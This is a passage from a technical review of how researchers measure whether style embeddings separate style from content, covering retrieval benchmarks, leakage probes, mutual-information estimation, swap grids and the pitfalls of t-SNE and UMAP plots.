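| SCFlow | 80.7 | 80.8 | 55.9 | 67.0 |
| CAtFM | 93.2 | 88.3 | 65.0 | 71.0 |

CAtFM leads CLIP by 54 points on the training styles, 27 points on new styles from the same generator, and 3 points on real art. CLIP and CSD were not trained on these generated images, so the 54-point lead partly reflects CAtFM's training on them.

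The style columns measure only how well the style codes capture style. To check whether content leaks into the codes, Li and colleagues compared them with written descriptions of the content. The average cosine similarity was 0.063 for CAtFM and 0.140 for SCFlow, so CAtFM leaks less by this measure. The figures don't show how much content remains, because there is no baseline for similarity to descriptions of unrelated images.

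The two studies report conflicting results on WikiArt. *SCFlow* reported a recall at 1 of 65.3% for its own method, 64.6% for CSD and 59.4% for CLIP. The figures for CSD and CLIP match those of Somepalli and colleagues exactly, although SCFlow's score is an average over five new random splits of the collection. When Li and colleagues tested all the methods themselves, SCFlow scored slightly below CLIP. SCFlow's advantage on real art is therefore doubtful, and CAtFM's is small.

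### Traces of the tool

Software that redraws images can leave its own marks, such as a typical texture or a way of smoothing edges, so an embedding may learn how one program renders cubism instead of what cubist paintings have in common. Ruta and colleagues tested this with three programs, NeAT, PAMA and SANet. The table gives the mean average precision for style, out of 100.

| Training images from | Tested on NeAT | Tested on PAMA | Tested on SANet |
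|---|---|---|---|
| NeAT | 85.3 | 51.0 | 67.5 |
| PAMA | 69.2 | 62.9 | 51.9 |
| SANet | 80.2 | 56.2 | 74.6 |
| All three | 83.9 | 67.5 | 74.8 |

In each column, training on the program used for the test worked better than training on either of the others alone. Training on all three nearly matched or exceeded the best single program in every column. Using several programs reduces dependence on any one of them, though it can't remove marks they all share.

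Training on generated images can make an embedding worse on real art. The margin-loss network took CLIP embeddings as input but scored 41.8% on WikiArt, where CLIP alone scored 68.1%. Li and colleagues attribute such results to overfitting to synthetic data. Somepalli and colleagues found a similar drop in a CLIP model that other researchers had fine-tuned on synthetic pairs with matching styles. Its recall at 1 on WikiArt was 25.6%, compared with 52.2% for an ordinary CLIP model of similar size. A version based on the vision model DINO didn't have this problem.

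The newer dataset *OmniStyle2* (2025) starts from finished artworks and generates a natural-looking picture of what each one shows, so the styled half of each pair is an unmodified artwork, though some of these artworks are themselves synthetic. *MegaStyle* (2026) generates its test images from text, with 32 content prompts in each of 2,400 styles absent from its embedding's training data. The embedding found an image in the right style 87% to 88% of the time. A single generator, Qwen-Image, made all the test images, so the score doesn't measure how well the embedding handles styles that people painted.

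Training on real art doesn't guarantee good results on other real art either. *StyleDecoupler* (Jia, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) presents WeART, a collection of 280,000 artworks whose artists overlap with WikiArt's by only 3%. The table gives the share of queries whose nearest neighbour was a correct match.

| Embedding | WikiArt | WeART | Chinese art in WeART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 58.4% | 66.8% | 52.5% |
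| CSD | 63.1% | 60.2% | 37.8% |

CSD did better than CLIP on WikiArt but worse on WeART. However, WeART doesn't show every style with every content, so some of CLIP's lead there may come from recognising subjects.

When no crossed data exist, researchers can at least test on content that was absent from training. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) took 2,669 Reddit authors who had each written in at least ten of the site's forums, trained on some of each author's forums and tested on others. Accuracy was lower than with a random split of the same size, but the right author was still among the top eight candidates 68.4% of the time. Some of that success may come from content, because an author can bring up the same job or hobby in every forum.

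## Trained probes and estimates of information

A nearest-neighbour search can miss a digit that an embedding records in one very small coordinate. A trained probe can find it, because training can give that coordinate a large weight. To test a style embedding for leakage of the digit, a researcher can take five steps:

1. Freeze the network and embed a set of labelled images.
2. Divide the images into a training set and a test set, keeping near-duplicates on the same side.
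3. Train a classifier to predict the digit from the training embeddings.
4. Compare its accuracy on the test embeddings with chance, which is the share of the most common digit.
5. Train another classifier to predict slant, to check that the embedding still holds the wanted factor.

Accuracy above chance in step 4 proves that the embedding contains information about the digit. The classifier never receives the image, so its predictions can't hold more information about the digit than the embedding does. For two equally common classes, an accuracy of a guarantees a minimum number of bits:

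$$I(U;G)\;\ge\;1-h(a),\qquad h(a)=-a\log_2 a-(1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

An accuracy of 100% guarantees the full 1 bit, and 56% guarantees about 0.01 bits.

An accuracy of 50% doesn't guarantee that the embedding holds any information about the class, but it could still hold up to 1 bit. The information may be in a form that this classifier can't detect, or can't learn to detect from this much data. The chance-level scores for the style codes of LORD and of Mathieu and colleagues are therefore weaker evidence than the high scores that revealed leakage in other methods.

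### A new probe after adversarial training

In adversarial training, the class predictor that the encoder learns to defeat serves as a built-in probe. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg tested whether that predictor's failure shows that the information is gone. They trained an encoder on 166,000 tweets to predict whether the emoji removed from a tweet was positive or negative. A gradient reversal layer was supposed to remove information about the tweet author's race, which had been estimated from location and wording. Both labels were balanced, so guessing would score 50%.

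After 50 passes through the data, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy on 10,000 development tweets. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, with the adversary's architecture and on the same training tweets. The attacker's accuracy on the development tweets was 56.0%. The standard error is half a percentage point, so chance doesn't explain the difference. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%.

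They repeated the test with a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user. The table gives the attacker's accuracy. In every case, the adversary's own accuracy stayed within about four points of 50%.

| Task | Attribute | No adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

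Adversarial training removed some of the information about race but very little about gender or age. Judged by the adversary's score, nearly all of this information would have appeared to be gone.

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the encoder had removed the protected attribute from the embeddings of its own training tweets but failed to generalise to new ones. Attackers trained on 90% of those training tweets and tested on the other 10% still scored 58.1% to 64.3%, so the attribute had not been removed even there. A likelier explanation for the attackers' success is that the adversary trains against an encoder that keeps changing, while the attackers train on a fixed one.

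Strengthening the adversary had mixed results. In the emoji task, training with five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy at predicting race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but training with two raised it to 57.4%, and with ten the encoder couldn't learn the main task. In one run, an attacker predicted gender with 42.8% accuracy. That also counts as leakage, because with two balanced classes, reversing every answer would give 57.2%.

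### What a linear probe can miss

Suppose a style code has two coordinates, each equal to 1 or −1. The coordinates have the same sign for 3s and opposite signs for 7s, with all combinations equally common. Each coordinate averages zero for both digits, so logistic regression, the usual linear probe, can do no better than give every image a 50% probability of being a 3. But the product of the coordinates is 1 for every 3 and −1 for every 7, so a small nonlinear network could learn to identify the digit every time.

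Bach and colleagues used a linear probe in their audit, so the 21% accuracy they found after gradient reversal may understate the leakage.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, found such hidden information about the patient's sex, the unwanted attribute, in networks that diagnose disease from chest X-rays. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen man gets a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes scored 0.98 on networks trained in the ordinary way and still about 0.95 after adversarial training.

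They also compared 51 configurations of removal methods on one diagnosis, edema (excess fluid in the lungs). The table shows four of the results. "Linear erasure" here means expanding the representation with random nonlinear features and then removing what a linear probe could recover.

| Method | Diagnosis (AUROC) | Sex (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.840 | 0.961 |
| Linear erasure | 0.818–0.836 | 0.831–0.905 |
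| Obliviator | 0.749–0.759 | 0.500–0.514 |
| Constant output | 0.500 | 0.502 |

After linear erasure, linear probes scored near chance while nonlinear ones still recovered much of the information about sex. The constant output, identical for every patient, passed the leakage test perfectly but was useless for diagnosis. Obliviator, a nonlinear removal method, also passed but clearly reduced diagnostic accuracy. The comparison used one random seed, so it is stronger evidence that linear probes can miss remaining information than it is for any ranking of the removal methods.

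In their main experiments, Parikh and colleagues trained several kinds of probe, including logistic regression, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, and reported the highest score. This is sensible when testing for leakage, since one successful probe is enough to show it. However, the highest of several scores will tend to be slightly above 0.5 even if nothing leaks. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure would give a fairer chance level.

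### Control tasks

A powerful probe can also succeed by memorising. In Mathieu and colleagues' NORB test, for example, a probe might learn the category of each of the 25 toys separately, even if the embedding doesn't place trucks near one another.

A control task, an idea from research on language models, tests for this. The researcher assigns each toy at random to one of five invented groups and trains the same kind of probe to predict the group. If the probe does well on new photographs of the same toys, it must have memorised which toy belongs to which group, because the toys in a group have nothing else in common. The difference between the probes' accuracy on real categories and on invented groups indicates how far the embedding itself is organised by category.

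Leakage still matters when the probe also has high accuracy on the control task. A probe can memorise the toys only if their embeddings differ, so the result proves that the style code identifies individual toys. Control tasks are more useful for testing claims about the wanted factor, such as that an embedding represents slant in the same way for every digit. Testing the probe on digits it wasn't trained on checks that claim more directly.

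### Probing within one value of the wanted factor

If 7s lean more than 3s, a probe can predict the digit from slant alone. Elazar and Goldberg had the same problem with a dataset in which men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. They trained and tested their attacker, a probe that predicts gender, on balanced data so that it couldn't succeed just by recognising sentiment.

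Removing all information about the digit from such data would damage the measurement of slant, and the minimum damage is easy to calculate. Suppose 20% of 3s and 60% of 7s lean right, and the style code has the same distribution for both digits. Any rule that judges slant from the code must label the same share p of each digit as right-leaning. Its error rate is at least |0.2 − p| on the 3s and |0.6 − p| on the 7s, and these add up to at least 0.4 whatever p is. In general, if π₀ and π₁ are the true shares in the two groups, the error rates satisfy

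$$e_0+e_1\;\ge\;|\pi_0-\pi_1|$$

Parikh and colleagues measured this effect on Dutch census data. The task was to predict whether someone had a high-level occupation, and sex was again the unwanted attribute. They removed half of the women in high-level occupations from the data to widen the difference between the sexes. The last column gives the probe's score on comparisons only between people with the same occupation level.

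| Training | Occupation | Sex | Sex, same occupation level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Same distribution for both sexes | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Same distribution within each level | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Matching the overall distributions left the ordinary probe barely able to predict sex, but it greatly reduced task accuracy, and sex could still be predicted among people with the same occupation level. Matching the distributions within each level barely reduced task accuracy. For a slant embedding on correlated data, the corresponding test is to group the digits by measured slant and probe for the digit within each group.

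### Why the measurement needs noise

A probe's accuracy gives only a lower bound on I(U;G), so researchers have also tried to estimate the mutual information itself. For an ordinary network, the exact value may be a poor measure of what training achieved. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that in a deterministic network with strictly increasing activation functions, such as tanh, the mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for discrete ones.

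The same reasoning applies to a factor. If no two images receive exactly the same embedding, the embedding identifies the image and therefore the digit. I(U;G) is then the full 3.3 bits, even if the network's weights are random. With the noise η that Murphy and colleagues add to the finished embedding, the quantity to estimate becomes

$$I(U+\eta;G),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Other researchers build the noise into the network and train with it. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes experiments in which such networks performed similarly to ordinary ones when the noise was small.

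Suppose one coordinate separates 3s from 7s by 0.01, and another separates left-leaning from right-leaning digits by 4. With noise of standard deviation σ, the best possible probe for two classes a distance d apart draws its boundary halfway between them and has accuracy Φ(d/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Noise σ | Digit, 0.01 apart | Slant, 4 apart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
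| 0.001 | 100.0% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 69.1% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 52.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 50.2% | 97.7% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 57.9% |

Without noise, the embedding determines both the digit and the slant exactly. Noise with σ = 1 reduces the information about the digit from 1 bit to about 0.00002 bits, so the embedding appears to isolate slant. Whether an embedding isolates a factor in this sense therefore depends on the scale of the noise.

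The choice of σ therefore needs justifying. Multiplying every embedding by 100 would not change the order of the nearest neighbours, but it would put the digits a distance of 1 apart and raise the probe's accuracy at σ = 1 from 50.2% to 69.1%. Murphy and colleagues take the scale from the training loss. With squared distance, the loss depends on exp(−‖u−v‖²/τ), so its natural unit of length is √τ. If τ is 1, closing a gap of 0.01 between two points changes the exponent by only 0.0001, which barely affects the loss. They set σ to τ in the main text, which suits ordinary distance, but explain in the supplement that √τ is the right scale for squared distance.

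### Estimating the information with a neural network

To estimate I(U+η;G), Murphy and colleagues used a method called MINE. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, train a "statistics network" T that gives a score to an embedding u and a factor value g. It relies on the inequality

$$I(U;G)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{p(u,g)}\big[T(u,g)\big]-\log\mathbb{E}_{p(u)p(g)}\big[e^{T(u,g)}\big]$$

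The first average is over true pairs, in which each embedding comes with its own image's factor value. The second is over pairs made by shuffling the factor values. Training adjusts T to maximize the right-hand side, which means giving high scores to true pairs and low scores to pairs that occur only by shuffling.

For example, take two equally common digits that the embedding separates perfectly. Suppose T is 1 for a correct pairing and −1 for a wrong one. Half of the shuffled pairs are correct by accident, so the estimate is

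$$1-\ln\!\left(\frac{e^{1}+e^{-1}}{2}\right)\approx0.566\ \text{nats}\approx0.82\ \text{bits}$$

(A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) If further training moves the scores to 5 and −5, the estimate reaches 1.00 bits, the true value. MINE has the same weakness as probes. A poorly trained T gives too low an estimate, so an estimate near zero may mean only that T failed to find the information.

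The estimate can also be too high. The formula is a lower bound only when its averages are exact, and in practice they come from samples. The logarithm of a sample average is too low on average, so subtracting it biases the estimate upward. *Neural Mutual Information Estimation for Channel Coding* (2020) points out that MINE's estimate is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound. Belghazi and colleagues prove that it converges to the true value with a suitable network and enough data. In their tests on random variables whose mutual information was known, it was almost exact for a pair of single numbers and clearly better than a nearest-neighbour estimator in 20 dimensions.

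For Shapes3D, Murphy and colleagues trained a separate statistics network for each of the six factors. Each network had three layers of 128 units and trained for 20,000 steps. They averaged each reported estimate over 256,000 samples and repeated the measurement at 40 noise levels. Information about the inactive factors disappeared before the noise reached √τ, while information about the isolated factors remained at higher noise levels. When they trained networks at other temperatures, the cutoff moved with √τ, though training often failed when the temperature was too high. Ordinary classifiers trained on the noisy embeddings showed the same pattern, so it is less likely to come from an error peculiar to MINE.

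The sweep limits the claim of isolation on Shapes3D, because it showed that the embeddings did contain information about the inactive factors, but at distances smaller than √τ. A probe without added noise could detect differences that small, so its scores aren't comparable with Murphy and colleagues' estimates.

Someone who can average many noisy draws of a representation can recover information that the noise hides in a single draw. Averaging n draws divides the noise's standard deviation by √n. In the example above, a million draws at σ = 1 would reduce it to 0.001 and make the digits readable again. One of the methods that Parikh and colleagues tested produces a new random representation each time it processes an image. Probes for sex scored 0.502 to 0.536 on a single draw, but the method failed when tested on the average representation and on repeated draws.

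### Measures that need no factor labels

Probes and MINE both need labels for the factor in question. *Measuring the Biases and Effectiveness of Content-Style Disentanglement* (Liu, Thermos and colleagues, 2021) proposed two measures that need only the images and their codes. The "biases" in the title are restrictions that model design, training losses and data place on the codes. In this paper, content is the spatial layout of an image, and style is its colour and texture.

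Distance correlation compares two tables of distances, one between the content codes of every pair of images and one between their style codes. It is high if images with dissimilar content also tend to have dissimilar style. A low value can mean that the codes are well separated, but it can also mean that one code holds everything and the other is noise. The second measure, Information Over Bias (IOB), is meant to catch that case. It compares how well two new decoders redraw an image x, one working from the code z and the other from a constant:

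$$\mathrm{IOB}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{error when decoding a constant}}{\text{error when decoding }z}\right]$$

A ratio of 1 should mean that the code contains no information about the image. If the constant gives an error of 0.06 and the code gives an error of 0.03, the ratio is 2.

Liu, Thermos and colleagues checked both measures on computer-drawn teapots. The true content was the teapot's outline, and the true style was its colour. For the last row of the table, they replaced two of the three colour values in the style code with viewing angles.

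| Content code | Style code | Distance correlation | IOB, content | IOB, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.17 | 1.73 | 2.47 |
| Random | True | 0.13 | 1.41 | 2.47 |
| True | Random | 0.05 | 1.73 | 0.76 |
| True | Colour and angles | 0.53 | 1.73 | 2.70 |

Distance correlation clearly detected the leaked angles. IOB was less reliable. A random content code contains no information about the image, but it scored 1.41, not far below the true content. A score above 1 is therefore weak evidence of information unless random codes of the same size score lower.

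Liu, Thermos and colleagues conclude from tests on three existing models that partly separated codes work better than fully separated ones. Some of the evidence is weak. In the task of outlining parts of the heart in medical scans, changing the decoder raised the overlap with experts' outlines from 0.62 to 0.75 out of 1, but the distance correlation barely changed, from 0.49 to 0.52. The new decoder may have improved the outlines for reasons unrelated to separation.

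### Information that is present but unused

None of these measurements shows whether a model uses the information it contains. Elazar and Goldberg inferred from the leakage in their encoders that the classifiers' decisions probably depend on demographic attributes. Parikh and colleagues reject that inference because symptoms of a disease may differ between the sexes, so a probe would still detect sex in a network that records only symptoms.

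A model is invariant to an attribute if changing that attribute, with everything else fixed, leaves the output unchanged. This is hard to test with patients' X-rays, because changing a patient's sex would also change the anatomy in the image. It is easy to test with Shapes3D, a dataset that has an image for every combination of factors. To test an embedding of orientation, a researcher could change only the floor hue, measure how far the embedding moves, and compare that with how far it moves when the object turns slightly. If changing the hue moves the embedding much less, hue has little effect on which images are nearest to each other, even if a probe can still predict the hue from the embedding.

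Such a trace is harmless in a search that compares embeddings by direction. It can matter if someone later trains another model on the embeddings, because that model can learn to amplify the trace, as a probe does.

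## What retrieval grids, swapped images and projections can show

Papers on style embeddings often include pictures alongside their scores, and some papers on handwriting include only pictures. A retrieval grid shows queries with their nearest neighbours. A swap grid shows images decoded from the content code of one input and the style code of another. A projection plots the whole embedding in two dimensions, with one dot per image. Each of these is evidence of separation only if it would look different had the separation failed.

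### A grid with one image per digit

Murphy and colleagues support their claim about MNIST with a ten-by-ten grid of images. The diagonal holds ten queries from the test set, one of each digit. The rest of each row holds the image nearest to the query from every other class, so the row for a 3 shows the nearest 0, the nearest 1 and so on. The row for a right-leaning 3 would look like this with four imaginary embeddings.

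| Embedding | Row for a right-leaning 3 |
|---|---|
| Isolates slant | Right-leaning digits of every class |
| Holds slant and digit | Right-leaning digits of every class |
| Holds only the digit | Digits with unrelated slants |
| Mirrors the slant of 7s | Right-leaning digits, except a left-leaning 7 |

The grid would look the same for the top two embeddings. Every row has to include every class, whatever the embedding contains, so the offset between classes, which the ABC loss ignores, would not change the grid. The grid is therefore not evidence that the embedding excludes the digit.

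The grid tests whether thickness and slant agree across digits, and would reveal whether the network used a different convention for each digit. The row and column of 9s are the hardest part of this test because the network never trained on 9s. But Murphy and colleagues give no score for digit style, and the grid has no row of random images for comparison. If a quarter of all digits have roughly the query's slant, about two of the nine images in a random row would match it by chance.

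A second figure shows the grids for CC-VAE and ML-VAE after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 passes through the data. ML-VAE's grid already resembled ABC's after one pass, long before its decoder could draw realistic digits. Judged by that early grid, ML-VAE was about as quick as ABC to organise digits by style. The resemblance had faded in the later grids, and judged by the late grid, ML-VAE failed to organise digits by style.

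The grids don't show why the order faded. The style code may have come to encode finer details of shape, which then outweighed slant in the distances, or it may have lost information about slant. Scores for slant and thickness at each stage would help settle this. The figure shows ABC after only one pass, so we can't tell from it whether ABC's order would last through longer training.

Two other grids in the paper are more informative because their searches cover all classes. One uses photographs of 28 people, each in nine poses under 64 lighting directions. Murphy and colleagues trained ABC to isolate either lighting alone or lighting and pose together. They compared each query's three nearest neighbours with those from a pretrained ResNet, outlining in orange the neighbours that matched the query exactly in every active factor. If identity dominated the embedding, the neighbours would show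 the same person as the query. They report that ABC retrieved matching images regardless of identity, while the ResNet features did not.

Only 27 of the roughly 16,000 other photographs, or about one in 600, share both the pose and the lighting of a given query. Exact matches are therefore unlikely to be luck, and a handful of them is good evidence that the embedding records both factors. They are little evidence that it would do so for new faces, because all 28 people were in the training data. The other grid, of 20 cars on turntables, has the same limitation.

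### What ten examples can prove

Suppose a researcher picks ten queries at random and all ten retrievals look right. If the true failure rate is p, ten successes in a row have probability (1 − p)¹⁰. The highest failure rate that would still produce n successes in n trials at least 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

which is the upper limit at 95% confidence.

| Successes, with no failures | Failure rate could be as high as |
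|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One failure among ten raises the limit from 26% to 39%. The grid of digits has 90 retrieved images, but they come from only ten queries. The nine images for each query are not independent trials, because an unusually easy query makes success more likely for all nine.

Ten matches in a row are enough to rule out luck. If a random image matches with probability 25%, that would happen by chance about once in a million attempts. A small grid can therefore show that an embedding contains some information about style, but not whether retrieval fails once in a hundred queries or once in four.

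Small grids are worse at revealing leakage. If the nearest neighbour in the whole gallery shares the query's digit 25% of the time, two and a half times the chance level, then in a grid of ten random queries, two or fewer neighbours would share the digit about 53% of the time, and most viewers would see no leakage in such a grid.

These calculations assume that the queries are chosen at random. If the chance level is 25%, a researcher who tries 40 queries on an embedding that captures no style can expect about ten matches by luck. A figure showing only those matches would look the same as one from an embedding that never failed.

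### When the style donor decides the digit

In a swap grid of handwritten digits, each row takes its content code from one image and each column takes its style code from another. If the codes are separate, every row shows one digit and every column shows one handwriting style. If the style code holds no style information, all the images in a row look alike. If the same style code produces a different slant for each digit, the slant changes from row to row within a column.

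The MNIST grid in *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* shows a different failure. Its rows look nearly identical, and the column determines the digit. Bach and colleagues tested swaps on 100 random pairs of test images for each of the 90 ordered pairs of different digits, and the result showed the style donor's digit in 96.5% of swaps. The classifier that judged the swaps was 99.4% accurate on real digits.

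With 9,000 swaps, sampling error is a fraction of a percentage point. But the result comes from one trained network, and another training run could give a different figure.

A grid in which the digit follows the style donor proves leakage, because this can happen only if the style code contains the digit. A grid that looks right is much weaker evidence that style and content are separate.

| Digit in the style code | Decoder | Swap grid |
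|---|---|---|
| Absent | Has only the content code to go by | Row decides the digit |
| Present | Ignores it | Row decides the digit |
| Present | Depends on it | Column decides the digit |

The case in the middle row occurs in practice. The adversarial method of Szabó and colleagues produced convincing swaps, but probes identified the digit from the method's style codes at least 96% of the time.

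One objection to the 96.5% figure is that the decoder may behave oddly when its two codes come from different digits, because in training both codes always came from the same image. Bach and colleagues measured how far the swapped pairs lay from the training pairs, relative to pairs from a single image. Swaps within a digit lay 1.2 times as far away and kept the digit, while swaps between digits lay 2.1 times as far away and mostly lost the content donor's digit. In the gradual blend between the two kinds of style donor, the digit changed well before the pair was as far out as a full swap. They conclude that distance doesn't explain the whole effect, but concede that the objection still has some merit.

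On CIFAR-10, the swaps were less clear-cut. The model's own classifier assigned 68.8% of them to the style donor's class and 4.2% to the content donor's. With per-class matching during training, the style donor's share fell to 38.5% and the content donor's rose to 20.0%. The style donor's share alone would overstate the improvement, because the share assigned to neither donor's class also rose, from 27% to about 41%.

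### Sharp images of the wrong digit

Reconstructions are weaker evidence than swaps because both codes come from the same image, so the digit comes out right whichever code the decoder takes it from. The reconstructions in the same experiment had a structural similarity of 0.983 to the originals, where 1 means identical. Clustering by content code put 99.15% of the digits in the correct cluster.

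But when the same network generated new digits with random style codes, only 16% belonged to the requested class. Five training runs also averaged 16%, so the failure isn't limited to one run.

The failed samples were clean, legible digits of the wrong class, and 8s were especially common. A page of these samples would look like a success to anyone who didn't know which digits the researchers had requested.

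### How t-SNE and UMAP distort distances

Most projections of embeddings come from t-SNE or UMAP, two methods that try to keep near neighbours together on the page. t-SNE starts by turning the distances from each item i into probabilities:

$$p_{j\mid i}=\frac{\exp\big(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\big(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}$$

It sets the width σᵢ for each item so that every item has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It then moves dots on the page until the neighbour probabilities between dots resemble those between items.

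Adding a constant C to every squared distance doesn't change a t-SNE plot, because the factor exp(−C/2σᵢ²) cancels, as the offset did in the ABC loss. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this property in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* to prove that any clustered plot could equally well come from data with hardly any separation.

The silhouette score, a standard measure of cluster separation, is the difference between the between-cluster and within-cluster distances, divided by the larger of the two. If items lie 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart between clusters, the score is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. Giving each item a large extra coordinate of its own can add 100 to every squared distance. The distances then become 10.05 and 10.44, and the score falls to 0.04. t-SNE can produce exactly the same plots in both cases.

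Bergam and colleagues built such an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and its plot was almost impossible to tell from the original. The impostor kept the order of all the distances, so a nearest-neighbour search would return the same items from both datasets. The plot correctly showed which cells were neighbours, but the gaps between clusters did not reliably show how different the clusters were.

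Plots can also hide real clusters. In another of their experiments, t-SNE separated two groups of high-dimensional points, but merged them into a single blob when Bergam and colleagues added one point at the overall mean. This is the more dangerous error in a test of leakage, because a researcher who colours a projection of style codes by digit wants to see mixed colours, and a plot that hides clusters will show mixed colours even if the codes cluster by digit.

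Bach and colleagues found a case of this kind. They made t-SNE plots, coloured by digit, of the codes they had tested with linear probes.

| Model | Digit from code | Digits visibly separate in t-SNE |
|---|---|---|
| F-CS-WAE | 100.0% | Yes |
| WAE-MMD | 93.0% | Yes |
| Variational autoencoder | 87.4% | No |
| FactorVAE | 75.9% | No |
| β-TCVAE | 73.9% | No |

The codes of three models reveal the digit about three-quarters of the time or more, but a reader with only the t-SNE plots would have concluded that they didn't reveal it. When Bach and colleagues projected codes onto the single direction along which the class averages varied most, some digits separated cleanly even where t-SNE had mixed them.

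UMAP has similar problems. *EmbedOR* (2025) reports that UMAP separated some pairs of items that were close in the data, both on MNIST and on a similar collection of clothing images. The paper measures closeness with its own distance, and it does not make the same claim about t-SNE.

### Running the projection again

Both methods involve randomness, so a second run may give a different picture. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP with its default settings up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. On some datasets, the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run. An analyst could pick the run that best suited a claim without changing any setting.

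Runs can also agree on a false pattern. When Nylund and colleagues projected points from a plain three-dimensional bell curve, nearly every run gave the same picture, with dense and sparse patches that reflected only noise in the sample. Rerunning UMAP on the same points repeats the mistake. The researchers suggest adding a little noise to the data before each run and plotting each point's median position. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the false patches with little effect on the usual quality scores.

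Principal component analysis, a simpler projection, avoids some of these distortions. It projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most, so it can bring points closer together but never push them apart. Murphy and colleagues used it to plot 256 embeddings from Shapes3D, coloured by each factor in turn. The two plotted directions held more than 98% of the variation, so the plots show large distances fairly accurately. The remaining variation could still identify a factor, and when they measured with very little added noise, they did find traces of the factors that training had held constant.

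Their plot of MNIST style embeddings contains only the withheld 9s, so it can't show whether different digits occupy separate regions.

### How researchers and viewers choose plots

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers that used projections to analyse data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. They conclude from earlier evaluations that the two methods suit tasks such as finding neighbours or clusters, but not judging how far apart classes are. For that, they recommend principal component analysis or a related method. The reviewed papers often used t-SNE and UMAP for the unsuitable tasks.

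Jeon and colleagues accept that these plots can show how far classes mix. Using them to test for leakage calls for caution, because a probe could still separate the digits in the models where t-SNE showed them mixed. A plot built from neighbours can miss the same small differences that a nearest-neighbour search misses.

More than 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method, and nearly all omitted the settings and random seed. In interviews with 12 researchers, five said it was hard to choose a final plot because the result changed so much with the settings. Three said they used UMAP because reviewers might criticize a less familiar method.

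Misreading is common outside that sample too. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that authors often interpret distances between clusters in plots that do not preserve those distances. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) advises removing tick marks from such plots, because tick marks can lead readers to think the distances are measurable.

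*Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections* (Doh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports a user study in which people who work with projections tended to favour eye-catching plots over faithful ones. The bias grew when colours marked the labels and when people had less time to look. Plots in papers on style embeddings usually colour the points by label, and few readers study them for long.

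Separate clusters of colour look impressive in a plot of content codes, but in a plot of style codes coloured by digit, they are a sign that information about the digit has leaked into the style codes.

### What pictures can reveal

A score measures only labeled factors. MNIST has no labels for thickness or slant, but both are obvious in the grids of retrieved digits. A grid might also show that an embedding groups digits by their position in the frame or by a gap in the stroke. If the same 7 appears in many rows, it may be a hub, or the embedding may contain little information about style.

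Looking at the images can also reveal that a score is misleading. When Bach and colleagues fitted the distribution of style codes to each class on CIFAR-10, the model's own classifier recognised the requested class in 68.1% of the images, compared with 41% for the separate classifier. It was often unclear by eye what the images showed. The images within each class had also become too similar, which the accuracy score didn't measure.

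Looking at neighbours is also a quick way to find out whether training has picked up an easy but unwanted factor, as ABC did with hue on Shapes3D. Counting can then establish how common it is.

### A stricter protocol

For a retrieval grid, a researcher could work through these steps:

1. Choose at least 59 queries at random, and record the random seed before looking at any results. Print the first ten and count all of them.
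2. Search the whole gallery apart from the query itself and near-duplicates, so that leaked content can appear. Show a second grid with one neighbour from each class to test whether style agrees across classes.
3. Under each row, add one row of random images and another of the nearest images by raw pixels. In the grid with one image per class, choose the baseline images from the same classes.
4. Shuffle the rows, hide which method produced each one, and ask at least two people a narrow question, such as which images lean the same way as the query.
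5. Report the number of matches for every method and baseline, with confidence intervals based on the number of queries, and report how often the raters agreed.

Studies that use raters need to report how well they agree, because even trained raters differ. When two members of Jeon's team independently sorted papers into categories, their initial agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they needed three rounds of discussion to resolve their differences. Software can replace raters for factors it can measure, such as slant in MNIST, which leaves the raters free to look for properties that nobody has measured.

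A swap grid should use random donors from every ordered pair of classes. A classifier that was not used to train the model should then label the swapped images, to count how many match the class of the content donor, the style donor or neither. A second count should record how many images took on the style donor's style, since a network that ignored the style code would still get every digit right.

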